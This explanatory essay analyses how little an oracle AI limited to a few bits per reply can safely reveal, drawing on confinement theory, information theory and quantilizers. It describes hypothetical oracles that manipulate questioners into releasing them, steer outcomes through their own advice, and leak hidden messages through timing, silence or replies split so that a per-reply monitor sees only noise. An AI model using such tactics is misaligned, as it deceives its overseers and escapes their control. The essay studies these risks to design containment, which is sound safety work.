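# How much can safely be learned from an oracle AI that may say only a few bits at a time

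## What is a low-bandwidth oracle, and why restrict its replies?

An oracle AI acts on the world only by answering questions. A person (the questioner) reads the reply and decides what to do with it; the system itself has no robot arm, bank account or internet connection. LessWrong's reference page *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Computer scientists also use "oracle" for a module that a larger program consults for one kind of task. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) points out that software that computes integrals is already a primitive oracle for mathematics in this sense. Writers on AI safety usually mean a general question-answering system that may be far more intelligent than the people who consult it and may have different aims from theirs.

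An oracle is appealing because a system that can affect the world only through its user might do useful work before anyone knows how to give an AI the right values. Researchers still propose such designs. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites as a prominent example the "Scientist AI" that Bengio and colleagues described in 2025. It combines a model that generates theories to explain data with a machine that answers questions from those theories, and it is meant to have no goals of its own.

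Even if engineers stop an oracle from reaching a network or signalling through its power supply, it can still influence the people who read its answers and act on them. Closing that route would make the oracle useless. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) warned that an advanced oracle "can literally offer us the world". It could promise an end to poverty and disease, work out each reader's weak spots, and find an argument that makes releasing it seem morally right. Altruistic readers would be vulnerable too, because the oracle could tailor its offer to them.

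### From confining programs to restricting answers

The engineering problem is much older than the worry about superintelligence. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on her private data and fears that it will pass the data to the program's owner. The confinement problem is to prevent the program from transmitting information to anyone except its caller. The simplest leaks he listed include writing to a file in the owner's directory. A program can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that a second program running alongside can read a message in the slowdowns. Lampson called channels of this second kind covert, meaning that nobody intended them to carry information at all. Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, gives the example of an AI that controls its own cooling fan and uses it to send Morse code.

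Lampson's most instructive example of a leak is the bill. The program's owner has to receive it, so the channel is legitimate, but the program can encode stolen data in the amount. If the customer restricts the form that bills may take, the leak shrinks to "a few bits or tens of bits" (a bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options). To eliminate the leak, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything the program puts into the channel, for example by calculating the bill herself from a published price list. For covert channels, where enforcing masking may take substantial resources, he offered a less demanding alternative, which is to accept some leakage and bound the channel's capacity.

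When the untrusted program is an oracle, the person at risk is the caller. Lampson's definition doesn't cover this risk because it exempts the caller, who is supposed to receive the output. Masking doesn't help with the answer either, because a questioner who could dictate the answer would not need to ask. The remaining option is bounded capacity, and a low-bandwidth oracle is roughly that idea applied to the answer.

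The restriction first appeared as one of many precautions. Sarma and Hay's overview of control methods lists physical containment, running the oracle in a simulated world, resetting it after each question so that it cannot manipulate its user over a long conversation, and allowing it to answer only "yes" or "no". Opinions on how much these methods help were lukewarm. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) judged oracles "not particularly safe", because people can fall into traps or come to depend on them, but still strictly safer than AIs that are free to act.

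Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, reviewed existing confinement schemes, pointed out their shortcomings and proposed a protocol that he hoped might delay the harm. The protocol allows only "safe questions", which humans could answer without help, given enough time. For example, a scientist might have two candidate cures for cancer, each needing about three years to test, and no reason to prefer either. She asks the AI which to test first. The reply fits into one bit, both replies seem equally likely beforehand, and a bad reply delays her by three years, as an unlucky guess would. But probably few questions worth asking a superintelligence are choices between two evenly matched options that people could have resolved themselves. A run of good replies would also tempt the scientist to loosen the rules a little each time.

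### The 2017 model

The protocol for safe questions doesn't specify what the AI is trying to achieve, so it is hard to tell which restrictions matter. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke supplied such a description in 2017, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Armstrong's post *Oracle paper* compares their problem to cryptography, in that Alice must get her answer from the oracle without an eavesdropper, Eve, getting any key information from it.

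1. The oracle has a set of possible outputs and chooses the one with the highest expected reward. The reward is a number that its makers define, for instance a score for accuracy.
2. The box holds, so the output is the only thing through which the oracle affects anything.
3. At least one of the possible outputs leads to escape. Someone reads it and releases the oracle, or gives it control over whatever pays out the reward.
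4. An escaped oracle can secure the maximum reward for itself, and the oracle is clever enough to find the output that gets it there.

Suppose the maximum reward is 1 and an honest answer earns h on average, where h is less than 1 because the question is hard. An oracle that can write at length can give its honest answer and add a paragraph that has probability p of getting it released, which would earn it the maximum reward. Its expected reward is then p + (1 − p)h, which is larger than h for every p above zero. If h is 0.8 and p is 0.01, the expected reward is 0.802. So the oracle has an incentive to manipulate even when the attempt will almost certainly fail, provided that nobody notices the attempt and reduces the reward for it.

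Under these assumptions, making the oracle honest by argument or inspection looks hopeless, but the questioner can still shrink its set of outputs. Before the oracle runs, the questioner writes down a list L of allowed answers. A simple program outside the oracle's control passes on only the entry the oracle picks, so the oracle cannot send the added paragraph. If no entry on L leads to escape, the oracle can do no better than pick the entry with the highest honest score.

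Safety then depends on whether L really is harmless, so the list has to be short. A questioner can consider what she would do on reading each of five entries, but nobody can vet the roughly 10^143 possible messages of 100 characters in plain letters and spaces. If she doesn't know how long a message must be before it becomes dangerous, she has to err towards a smaller list, which will often be too small to answer the question well.

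The list L also has to cover every signal the oracle controls. If the oracle can choose when to reply, or whether to reply at all, it has more options than L has entries, as with Lampson's bill and the slowdowns. A program that releases every reply at a preset time, and sends a default reply if the oracle gives none, would remove most of these extra options.

### Why the reward must be episodic

A list of harmless replies is not enough if the oracle cares about the distant future, because it could still choose among them to help itself escape. Suppose it maximises its total reward over ten years. It could name stocks that make its questioner rich, so that she trusts it, buys it better hardware and eventually allows it longer replies. Or it could give a less accurate reply this week to nudge her towards a project that would free it in year six.

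The model therefore requires an episodic reward. An episode is the period over which the reward is computed, and an episodic oracle is indifferent to what happens afterwards, including whether a questioner trusts it next month. Short episodes are better because they leave less time for an oracle to escape and rig its score before its makers compute it. But an episode must last until somebody can check the answer.

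A commenter under Armstrong's post asked whether this assumes that the AI will play nice. Armstrong replied that the makers give the oracle its reward function, so they can in theory write an episodic one, and can train the oracle episodically if it needs training. This is a good answer for a machine that actually maximises the function its makers wrote, but it is weaker for a system that acquires its aims in training. Weekly scores select for systems that do well each week, and a system with ten-year plans may also do well each week to stay in use. The guarantee therefore covers only reward maximisers with a short horizon, not all untrustworthy AIs.

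### Picking a stock

The standard example is an oracle that picks shares. The questioner gives it a list L of companies and asks which one's share price will rise the most, in proportion, over the coming week. When the week is up she ranks the companies by their rise and pays the oracle

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where o is the company it named, r(o) is that company's rank (1 for the largest rise) and |L| is the number of companies on the list. With five companies the denominator is 4. Naming the best performer earns (5 − 1)/4 = 1, the runner-up earns 0.75, the middle one 0.5, the fourth 0.25 and the worst nothing. An oracle that named a company at random would average 0.5, so anything it scores above that over many weeks is a sign of skill.

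Because R falls in equal steps with rank, the oracle does best by naming the company with the best expected rank, which may not be the one most likely to come first. Suppose company A has a 40% chance of coming first and a 60% chance of coming last, while company B is certain to come second. The expected reward is 0.4 for naming A and 0.75 for naming B, so the oracle names B, even though the questioner asked for the winner and B cannot win. A questioner who cares only about the winner should set the reward to 1 for first place and 0 for anything else. One who wants a decent investment may prefer the original formula.

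The questioner reads the reply before the week is over, and if she has enough money, her purchase moves the price. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* treats this as a basic difficulty for oracle predictions in general and calls it performativity, meaning that the advice changes the outcome it was supposed to inform. Suppose company C would come second if left alone but first if the questioner bought it. The oracle names C, she buys, C comes first and the oracle collects its full reward. The reply was correct only because the oracle gave it. The oracle aimed only for a good score, but it got one by selecting which of five futures would happen.

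### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes that influence without limiting the number of bits. After the oracle writes its answer, a random device erases the answer with some small probability ε before anyone can read it. If the answer is erased, the episode continues until the true answer is known, and an automatic process then scores the erased answer and gives the reward. Otherwise the episode ends before the questioner starts to read, so nothing she does afterwards affects the oracle's reward. Because the oracle can earn a reward only when nobody has seen its message, it gains nothing from manipulation and does best to answer as if its answer would go unread. However, the questioner can ask only questions whose answers will become known without her reading the reply, the forecast she gets is for a world in which she didn't act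 on it, and when the device does erase an answer she has to resist asking again. The design also depends on the episodic assumption. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, one reader imagined an oracle that takes its own escape message as evidence that earlier oracles, reasoning the same way, sent theirs too, so that a freed one may arrive to release it just before shutdown.

### Information, freedom and harm

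The low-bandwidth design is easier to build, and it works for questions whose answers depend on what the questioner does. But its safety depends on a bit count, and it isn't obvious what that count measures. A single reply involves at least three quantities that people often confuse.

One measure of a reply is its information about the answer, meaning how much it reduces the questioner's uncertainty about what she asked. This depends on the oracle's skill and honesty as well as on the length of the list of allowed replies. If the oracle names a company at random, she learns nothing about share prices, however many companies are on the list.

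The oracle's freedom to steer the questioner depends on how many distinguishable replies it can send. This freedom can be large even when the replies carry little information. Suppose she asks a yes-or-no question and is already 99% sure that the answer is yes. An honest and perfectly informed reply will give her, on average, about 0.08 bits of information. But the oracle can still choose between two replies, so if she acts on whichever one it sends, it has a full bit of control over what she does.

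The harm that the steering can do, in lost money, years or lives, cannot be calculated from the number of bits alone. It depends on what the questioner will do after each reply, and so on her plans and resources at least as much as on the oracle. Suppose that one of the five companies sells the hardware that the oracle runs on. A questioner with a hundred dollars to invest can do little damage by following a bad tip, but a sovereign wealth fund could put billions into that company in response to the same one-word reply.

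## How much can a few bits reveal about one answer?

Shannon introduced the standard measure of information in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* in 1948. He set aside what messages mean and counted the messages a sender could have chosen. An engineer who builds a telegraph line doesn't know which message will come, so the line has to work for all of them. Someone questioning an untrusted oracle is in a similar position. She can't tell what the oracle is trying to achieve with a reply, but she can count the possible replies, and that count limits how much any of them can reveal.

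### Entropy and mutual information

Before she asks, the questioner is uncertain about the answer, X. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log2(1/p(x)),

where p(x) is the probability she gives to answer x. The term log2(1/p(x)) measures the surprise of learning that the answer is x. It is zero for an answer she was sure of and 3 bits for one to which she gave a chance of 1 in 8. Entropy is the average surprise.

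*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers a question with 1,024 possible answers, put to an oracle whose replies are safe only up to 5 bits. If the answers are equally likely, the entropy is log2 1,024 = 10 bits. Each answer can be labelled with ten binary digits.

Some uncertainty usually remains after the reply, Y. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is what remains on average, and mutual information is the reduction:

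I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

If the reply gives the first five digits of the label, five digits remain unknown and the mutual information is 5 bits. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the reply, which is at most log2 m for a list of m entries. So a reply from a list of 32 entries carries at most 5 bits about anything.

The questioner also can't get more information about X by analysing the reply, Y. If she computes Z from Y without using any other evidence about X, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), by the data-processing inequality.

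The same inequality applies to a program that stands between an AI and the outside world. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, applies it to language models that ask to use software tools. The model can write any request, but a program converts it into either one of D capabilities declared by the operator or a denial. At most log2(D + 1) bits therefore get through per request, where the extra 1 counts the denial. With ten declared capabilities, that is about 3.5 bits.

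### The guessing bound

Mutual information is an average, and the questioner may care more about how often she will be right. Suppose the answer list has 2^k entries, and the likeliest answer has probability p_max. Without the oracle, p_max is her best chance of guessing correctly. With the oracle, she has one guess g(y) ready for each possible reply y, so

P(correct) = Σ P(X = g(y) and Y = y) ≤ Σ P(X = g(y)) ≤ 2^k · p_max,

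where the sums run over the replies. The first inequality holds because dropping the condition Y = y can only raise each probability. The second holds because there are 2^k terms and none exceeds p_max.

With 1,024 equally likely answers and a 5-bit reply, the questioner's chance of guessing correctly is at most 32/1,024, or 1/32. An honest oracle can achieve this by sending the first five bits of the answer's 10-bit label, leaving 32 candidates to guess among. No other code can do better, because 32 possible replies can lead to at most 32 different guesses.

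The bound also covers things she never asked about. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) defines maximal leakage. If a signal's maximal leakage is ℓ bits, seeing the signal multiplies the chance of guessing any related secret by at most 2^ℓ. The same limit holds if the observer chooses what to guess after seeing the signal, or gets several guesses. Suppose an oracle has learned a random 40-bit password and hides as much of it as it can in a 5-bit reply about share prices. An eavesdropper's chance of guessing the password rises from 1 in 2^40 to at most 1 in 2^35.

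Because the bound is a ratio, it is weak for questions whose answers are easy to guess. One bit can take a questioner from a 50% chance of guessing correctly to certainty. In absolute terms, Issa and colleagues show that k bits of leakage raise the chance by at most 1 − 2^−k, which is 50 percentage points for one bit and about 97 for five.

### Why Fano's inequality gives a weaker limit

The better-known way to get from information to errors is Fano's inequality. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, state it for M equally likely answers. With information in bits, and X̂ for the questioner's guess, it reads

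P(error) ≥ 1 − (I(X;X̂) + 1) / log2 M.

By the data-processing inequality, her guess contains no more information about the answer than the reply did, so I(X;X̂) is at most 5 bits. Fano's inequality then gives an error probability of at least 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. This bound is weak, since the smallest achievable error is 31/32, or about 0.97. It allows a success rate of up to 60%, nearly twenty times the highest rate possible with a 5-bit reply.

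The gap arises because Fano's inequality uses only the average amount of information. An oracle could toss a coin, send the complete label on heads and send a blank on tails. It would convey 5 bits on average, and the questioner would be right slightly more than half the time. The inequality must hold for this oracle too, so it can't rule out that success rate. But this oracle needs 1,025 different replies, and the questioner has allowed only 32.

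Averages can also make a reply look safer than it is. Suppose that 31 of the 32 entries each name one particular answer and the last is "none of these". The questioner almost always receives the last entry, so the mutual information is only about 0.35 bits. Yet her chance of success is again exactly 1/32, because she occasionally learns the whole answer.

*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) gives a sharper example of a system that reveals a whole secret one time in eight. Measured by mutual information, seven-eighths of the secret seems safe, but an attacker gets the complete cryptographic key on about one attempt in eight. Counting the possible replies is a better way to set a safety limit, and gives 5 bits for both 32-entry lists. Fano's inequality is more useful when replies are noisy and a plain count overstates how much information they carry.

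### Several replies to one question

When there are two replies, the chain rule divides up their information:

I(X;Y1,Y2) = I(X;Y1) + I(X;Y2|Y1).

The last term is the information the second reply adds for someone who already has the first. Neither term can exceed the length of its reply in bits, so n replies of k bits each reveal at most nk bits. The replies multiply the chance of guessing the answer by at most 2^(nk), the number of possible sequences of replies.

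A questioner can't get past this limit by choosing each question in light of earlier replies, as in Twenty Questions. If she follows a fixed rule, the replies so far determine her next question, so a record of n yes-or-no replies still has only 2^n forms. Mestel proves more generally that the most a deterministic system can leak is the logarithm of the largest number of outputs the observer could see under any one strategy. Choosing questions at random doesn't help either, because she could make all her random choices before the first question and then follow a fixed rule.

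Adaptive questions can still reduce the average number of replies needed. Suppose four answers A, B, C and D have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If a questioner asks "Is it A?", then "Is it B?", then "Is it C?", and stops as soon as she knows the answer, she needs 1.75 questions on average, which equals the entropy of the distribution in bits. If she fixes her questions in advance, she needs two every time.

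Replies that overlap reveal less information than their total length in bits. Suppose the answer is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,024. Asking "Is it above 512?" yields one bit. If the questioner then asks "Is it above 256?", she already knows the reply if the first was yes, so the second reply adds only half a bit on average. Repeating a question adds nothing, although it may help her catch mistakes.

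This arithmetic assumes an honest oracle. If the questioner asks the same yes-or-no question twice, a dishonest oracle can contradict itself, so it can still choose among four pairs of answers.

Two replies can also reveal more together than separately. Suppose the oracle tosses a coin and sends the result, 0 or 1, as its first reply. For its second reply, it repeats that digit if the true answer is no and sends the other digit if the answer is yes.

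| True answer | Possible pairs of replies |
|---|---|
| No | 0 then 0, or 1 then 1 |
| Yes | 0 then 1, or 1 then 0 |

Each reply alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the answer, so it reveals nothing about the answer. The two replies together reveal it completely, because the answer is their exclusive-or (XOR). In the chain rule, the first term is zero and the second is one full bit.

Measuring the information in each reply separately and adding up the results can therefore underestimate what the replies reveal together. According to Scarlett and Cevher, the sum is a valid upper limit if the replies are independent of each other once the answer is known. The XOR pair violates this condition, since anyone who knows the answer can predict the second reply from the first. A monitor who checked each reply on its own for information on a forbidden subject would see only random bits.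 The limit of nk bits still holds, because the oracle sent two bits to reveal one.

### Silence and timing

An oracle can also convey information through silence and timing, so the count of possible replies has to include these options. Shannon's definition of channel capacity can include them. It is the logarithm of the number of different signals a channel allows in a time T, divided by T, as T becomes very large. In his telegraph example, the signals include the gaps between letters and words, and the capacity depends on how long each symbol lasts. A dot takes two units of time and a dash takes four, and the capacity is 0.539 bits per unit of time.

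If an oracle limited to "yes" and "no" can also stay silent, it has three possible answers, which raises its capacity from 1 bit to about 1.58 (log2 3). Armstrong and O'Rourke include a blank entry on their answer list for this case. Silence matters most when the list is short, and adding a blank to a list of 32 entries raises the capacity only from 5 bits to about 5.04.

The timing of an answer can carry far more information. If the oracle can choose to answer at any second within ten minutes, it has 600 options, which adds log2 600, or about 9.2 bits.

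| What the oracle controls | Distinguishable outcomes | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, at a fixed time | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no or silence, at a fixed time | 3 | 1.58 |
| Yes or no, at any second within ten minutes | 1,200 | 10.2 |
| Yes or no, at any millisecond within ten minutes | 1,200,000 | 20.2 |

A supposedly one-bit oracle that can choose the second at which it replies could name any of the 1,024 answers in a single reply. Even if the questioner doesn't notice when the reply arrives, a server log that records arrival times preserves the whole message for any person or program that reads it later.

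Attackers have exploited timing signals of about this size. Issa and colleagues cite work on Secure Shell, a program for logging in to remote computers that sends each keystroke as soon as the user types it. An eavesdropper can't read the encrypted keystrokes but can time them, and the timings reveal something about what was typed because some pairs of keys take longer to type than others. The cited researchers used this to shrink the search for a password by a factor of at least 250, or about 8 bits.

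A preset reply time and a default for silence bring the count back down to two. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a post on LessWrong, describes a filter that does both. It accepts a message only during the first ten minutes, and after exactly ten minutes it reports whether the oracle has solved the problem, so silence counts as a failure. The waiting time must also cover the filter's own work, because if the filter reported as soon as it finished, and some messages took longer to process, the oracle could control the delay by choosing which message to submit.

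A questioner who dislikes waiting could allow a few fixed release times. Allowing four would add two bits to what the reply can reveal. Adding a random delay to each reply is less attractive. Issa and colleagues compared the two approaches for side channels such as keystroke timing and found that rounding signals to a few allowed values generally leaks less than adding independent noise.

Doubling the time window for a single reply adds only one bit to what it can reveal, while each new question adds the full capacity of another reply. Mestel shows that leakage from any deterministic system with a finite number of internal states grows in one of these two ways, either with the logarithm of time or in proportion to it. He interprets logarithmic growth as safe and linear growth as dangerous. An oracle that answers a new question every ten minutes is in the dangerous class, even with perfect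 control of timing, so a limit on bits per reply also needs a limit on the number of replies.

### One bit and one paragraph

An ordinary chatbot answers in paragraphs. Shannon calculated that each symbol sent by a teletype, a telegraph that prints text using 32 symbols, carries at most 5 bits. At that rate, a paragraph of 600 characters carries at most 3,000 bits.

A real paragraph carries less information, because English is predictable. When Shannon picked letters and spaces at random with equal probability, he got gibberish, but when he picked words at random according to how often one follows another, the result came close to English. To pass as a normal reply, an oracle's text must be fluent, and fluent paragraphs are a tiny fraction of all strings of letters.

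Even a tiny fraction of the possible paragraphs can be an enormous number. If predictability reduces the content to one bit per character, a 600-character paragraph carries 600 bits, and the oracle can choose among about 4 × 10^180 paragraphs, compared with two options for a yes-or-no reply. If the question has 1,024 possible answers, the answer accounts for at most 10 of the 600 bits. The remaining bits, at least 590, are choices of wording, emphasis and supporting detail that the oracle can use for its own purposes.

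### What Shannon's measure leaves out

Mutual information is calculated as if the questioner saw every consequence of what she already knows, an ability philosophers call logical omniscience. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that no human has come close to it, and that a logically omniscient person would have no reason to reflect on facts she already knew.

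The assumption gives an odd result for mathematical proofs. Any provable theorem's proofs can be listed by length, then alphabetically, and the theorem determines which comes first. That first proof therefore has zero entropy for anyone who knows the theorem, so an oracle that sends it conveys no Shannon information. But a mathematician without the proof might search for it for a lifetime. If it is 1,000 bits long, there are about 10^301 strings of that length.

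Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that takes the reader's limits into account. Let V be the set of prediction methods that she can actually use. Her V-entropy is the lowest average surprise that any method in V achieves:

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of log2(1/f(Y|X)),

where f(Y|X) is the probability that method f gives to the true value of Y after seeing X. Usable information is the drop in V-entropy that new evidence brings. If V contains every possible method, both quantities reduce to Shannon's.

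Suppose a questioner picks a 100-digit number n at random and asks for the last digit of the n-th prime. Since n determines the digit, the digit's Shannon entropy given n is zero. But no known method could find that prime in her lifetime, and large primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often, so the best she can do is give each of those four digits a probability of 1/4. Her V-entropy is therefore 2 bits, and a correct reply gives her 2 bits of usable information.

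The data-processing inequality fails for usable information, as Xu and colleagues illustrate with decryption. Anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt a message, so its encrypted and plain forms have the same mutual information with whatever the message is about. But a human reader learns almost nothing from the message until it is decrypted, so decryption increases the usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes such cases more cautiously, as processing that makes existing information easier to use without creating any. The two descriptions are compatible because decryption increases what a limited reader can predict without increasing the total information in Shannon's sense.

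The order of messages also starts to matter. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note that the total Shannon information in two observations is the same in either order, but that some functions are easy to compute in one direction and hard in the other. If an oracle sends two large primes and then their product, the questioner could have calculated the product from the primes. If it sends the product first, the questioner may be unable to find the primes alone. They also propose a measure, epiplexity, of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. They designed it for choosing training data, and it doesn't directly measure how useful a proof is to its reader.

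The guessing bound holds even if the questioner isn't logically omniscient. Suppose that, with a k-bit reply and a given amount of computing, she finds the right answer with probability s. Without the oracle, she could toss k coins, treat the result as the reply, and carry on as before. The coins match the real reply with probability 2^−k, so she would succeed with probability at least s/2^k. A k-bit reply therefore multiplies her chance of success by at most 2^k over what she could achieve alone with the same computing power. In the primes example, a 2-bit reply raises her chance from 1/4 to 1, which is exactly the fourfold limit.

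If the questioner can recognise a correct answer, she can try all 2^k possible k-bit replies herself. A one-bit reply therefore helps her at most as much as doubling her computation would, and a 5-bit reply at most as much as a 32-fold increase. For a 10,000-bit proof the factor is 2^10,000, which is too large to be a practical limit.

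## Does a limit on bits also limit harm?

Limiting an oracle to k-bit replies limits what it can tell the questioner. It also limits the damage if and only if a reply chosen at random from the possible k-bit replies would almost never lead to disaster.

### The counting bound

Suppose the answer list has 2^k entries. For each entry y, let d(y) be the probability that disaster follows if the questioner receives y and acts on it. If somebody secretly replaced the oracle with a random draw from the list, the probability of disaster would be the average

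p = (1/2^k) Σ d(y).

A hostile oracle picks the entry with the largest d(y). None of these probabilities is negative, so the largest is at most their sum:

max d(y) ≤ Σ d(y) = 2^k · p.

Each extra bit therefore at most doubles the risk. If a random reply leads to disaster one time in a million, the limits are as follows.

| Bits per reply | Entries on the list | Highest probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
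| 1 | 2 | 0.0002% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | no guarantee |

At 20 bits the formula gives a number above 1, which rules nothing out.

The bound also holds when the oracle knows far more than the questioner. Suppose she asks which of 1,024 companies to invest in, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of hiding a fraud that would ruin her if she bought its shares. She can't tell which companies are fraudulent, but the oracle can. It can ruin her only if at least one company on the list is fraudulent, which has a probability of at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%.

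The true risk may be much lower than the bound. If the only danger is a market crash that would ruin her whichever company she bought, the oracle's choice makes no difference and the risk stays at one in a million.

The same arithmetic works for losses of any size, provided that every profit counts as a loss of zero. If a random tip then loses her $1 on average, a hostile 10-bit oracle can cost her at most $1,024 on average.

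### The same factor in quantilizers

Jessica Taylor used this reasoning in 2015 to restrain AI systems that act rather than answer questions. One of her examples is an AI whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Such a system looks for the action with the highest expected score, which may be something its makers never thought to forbid. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human might take. It ranks them by expected score and picks at random from the top few per cent.

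*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives the guarantee. If a quantilizer picks from the top 10% of actions, its expected harm is at most 10 times that of the ordinary distribution, and if it picks from the top 1%, at most 100 times. The bound holds because picking from the top 10% multiplies the probability of every action in that group by ten and drops the rest. Even if all the harmful actions are in the top 10%, harm becomes only ten times as likely. Picking one action in ten is a choice of about 3.3 bits, and one in a hundred is about 6.6.

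A system at one end of this scale picks from all the ordinary actions and merely imitates people. A full optimiser is at the other end, and *when to use quantilization*, a post on LessWrong, describes it as doomed because nothing limits its hidden costs. The post also explains that Taylor's rule is the natural compromise because, if a designer limits the factor by which the system may raise the probability of any action, quantilizing gives the highest expected score within that limit.

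A questioner could use the same idea to write her answer list by asking 32 human analysts for one recommendation each. The oracle would then choose among them. If one in 10,000 analyst recommendations would be disastrous, the oracle's choice has at most a 0.32% chance of being disastrous. As with a quantilizer, the risk is at most a small multiple of the human error rate, even though a quantilizer picks at random within its top group and a hostile oracle picks the worst entry it can find.

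MIRI also reported two weaknesses. First, the result depends strongly on the distribution of ordinary actions. If those actions are often harmful, multiplying their risk by ten may be intolerable. Second, quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason to worry is that a system that picks from the top 10% in each of ten rounds can make a particular sequence of ten actions up to 10^10 times as likely as it was under the ordinary distribution. The risk of a harm that depends on the whole sequence can grow by the same factor.

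### Max-information

Statisticians face a similar problem when they reuse data. A researcher looks at some results from a dataset and uses them to choose her next test on the same data. Each test might mislead her on only a tiny fraction β of possible datasets. But because her choice depends on the data, she may choose a test that misleads her on this dataset.

Suppose an analyst looks at a dataset, then uses the result to choose a second test on the same data. Suppose also that any test chosen without looking at the data would mislead her with probability at most β. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proved that if her first look can have only N different results, the second test misleads her with probability at most N·β. This is the counting bound in another setting. The dataset corresponds to the state of the world, the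 result of the first look to the oracle's reply, and the misleading test to a disaster.

They also defined a measure of information for which this kind of bound holds in general. The max-information between X and Y is the smallest k such that, for all possible values x and y,

P(X = x | Y = y) ≤ 2^k · P(X = x).

If replies have at most k bits of max-information, no reply makes any state of the world more than 2^k times as likely as it was before. If every fixed reply would lead to disaster with probability at most β, these replies lead to disaster with probability at most 2^k · β.

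A limit on mutual information gives no such protection. Dwork and colleagues note that with k bits of mutual information, the probability of a bad event can be as high as k/(2 log2(1/δ)), where δ is its probability when the reply is unrelated to the state of the world. If δ is one in a million and k is 1, the probability can reach about 2.5%. For a list of two entries, the counting bound is only 0.0002%. The two differ because mutual information is an average, which was also the reason for the gap with Fano's inequality.

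Max-information is useful for long outputs with random noise added, where counting the possible outputs would give a far too pessimistic bound. When there are few possible replies, counting gives a tighter bound. With 1,024 possible replies and β at one in a million, the counting bound is 0.1%, while the bound Dwork and colleagues derive using an approximate version of max-information is about 6%.

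### Where does p come from?

A statistician can often calculate β. Suppose she has 10,000 independent random observations, each between 0 and 1. A standard inequality shows that their average exceeds the true mean by 0.03 or more with a probability of at most e^−18, or about 1.5 in 100 million. Even after she multiplies this by 2^20 to account for a 20-bit look at the data, the risk of being misled is at most about 1.6%, which is tolerable in her case.

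No theorem gives the questioner the value of p, and she can't measure it by experiment either. To be 95% confident that p is below one in a million, she would have to act on about three million random replies without a disaster. She would also have to trust each reply as she would trust the oracle's, because p has to describe what happens when she does. If she knows that a reply came from a coin toss, she will treat it with suspicion.

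So p is a judgement about her own plans, and for some questions it is large. Suppose an engineer asks whether to open the gates of a dam, and one of the two replies would flood a town. A random reply would flood the town half the time, so p is 1/2. The counting bound for a one-bit reply is then 2 × 1/2 = 1, which offers no protection.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) rely on a bound of the same form in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* for their "Scientist AI", the predictor without goals. In their bound, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group of predictors that fit the training data about equally well. The second is the largest factor by which training can increase that share.

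The questioner can count the entries in an answer list, so she knows the multiplier exactly, but she has to guess the base rate. Bengio and colleagues have to argue that both numbers are small. They consider only harms that need many coordinated errors, and argue that the base rate is small because a random predictor would almost never make those errors. Their theorem doesn't cover harm from a single mistaken prediction, so the engineer at the dam couldn't rely on it.

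### The shortest harmful message

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest another way to keep the list safe. The questioner estimates K, the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and allows only messages shorter than K. If her estimate is right, no entry on the list is harmful and p is zero.

Under this rule, overestimating K by a single bit could raise the questioner's risk from zero to certainty. Suppose that exactly one 20-bit message is harmful and every shorter message is safe. A list of all the 19-bit messages is then safe. On a list of all the 20-bit messages, a message chosen at random is harmful about one time in a million, but a hostile oracle would choose the harmful one every time.

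K is also hard to determine, because the length at which a message becomes harmful depends on what its reader already has. A bank card's four-digit PIN takes about 13.3 bits, and a reader can do harm with it only if they also have the card. If a gang knows that one of a company's 1,000 employees is an informant, about 10 bits are enough to identify the informant. If the questioner has 32 documents on her computer, one of which contains a program that would release the oracle, five bits are enough to tell her to run it.

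K therefore depends on the whole situation, including the question and anything the questioner has agreed to do on receiving a given reply. At the dam, K is one bit. An estimate of K based only on the power of words, such as how long a text must be to persuade somebody, would miss all these cases.

### A short key to a large store

A k-bit reply can give the oracle more than k bits of control over the world. Suppose a control system accepts any program of up to a million bits, but only if it arrives with the correct 50-bit password, which was chosen at random. Someone who doesn't know the password has one chance in 2^50 of guessing it, so on average she can convey about a billionth of a bit to the system. If she learns the password, she can convey a million bits, so 50 bits of information have increased her control by almost a million bits.

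The counting bound still holds. The 50-bit reply raised her probability of getting in from 1/2^50 to 1, which is exactly the factor of 2^50 that the bound allows. But the bound limits only the probability of a disaster, and the size of the disaster depends on what the lock protects, which could be a diary or a weapons system.

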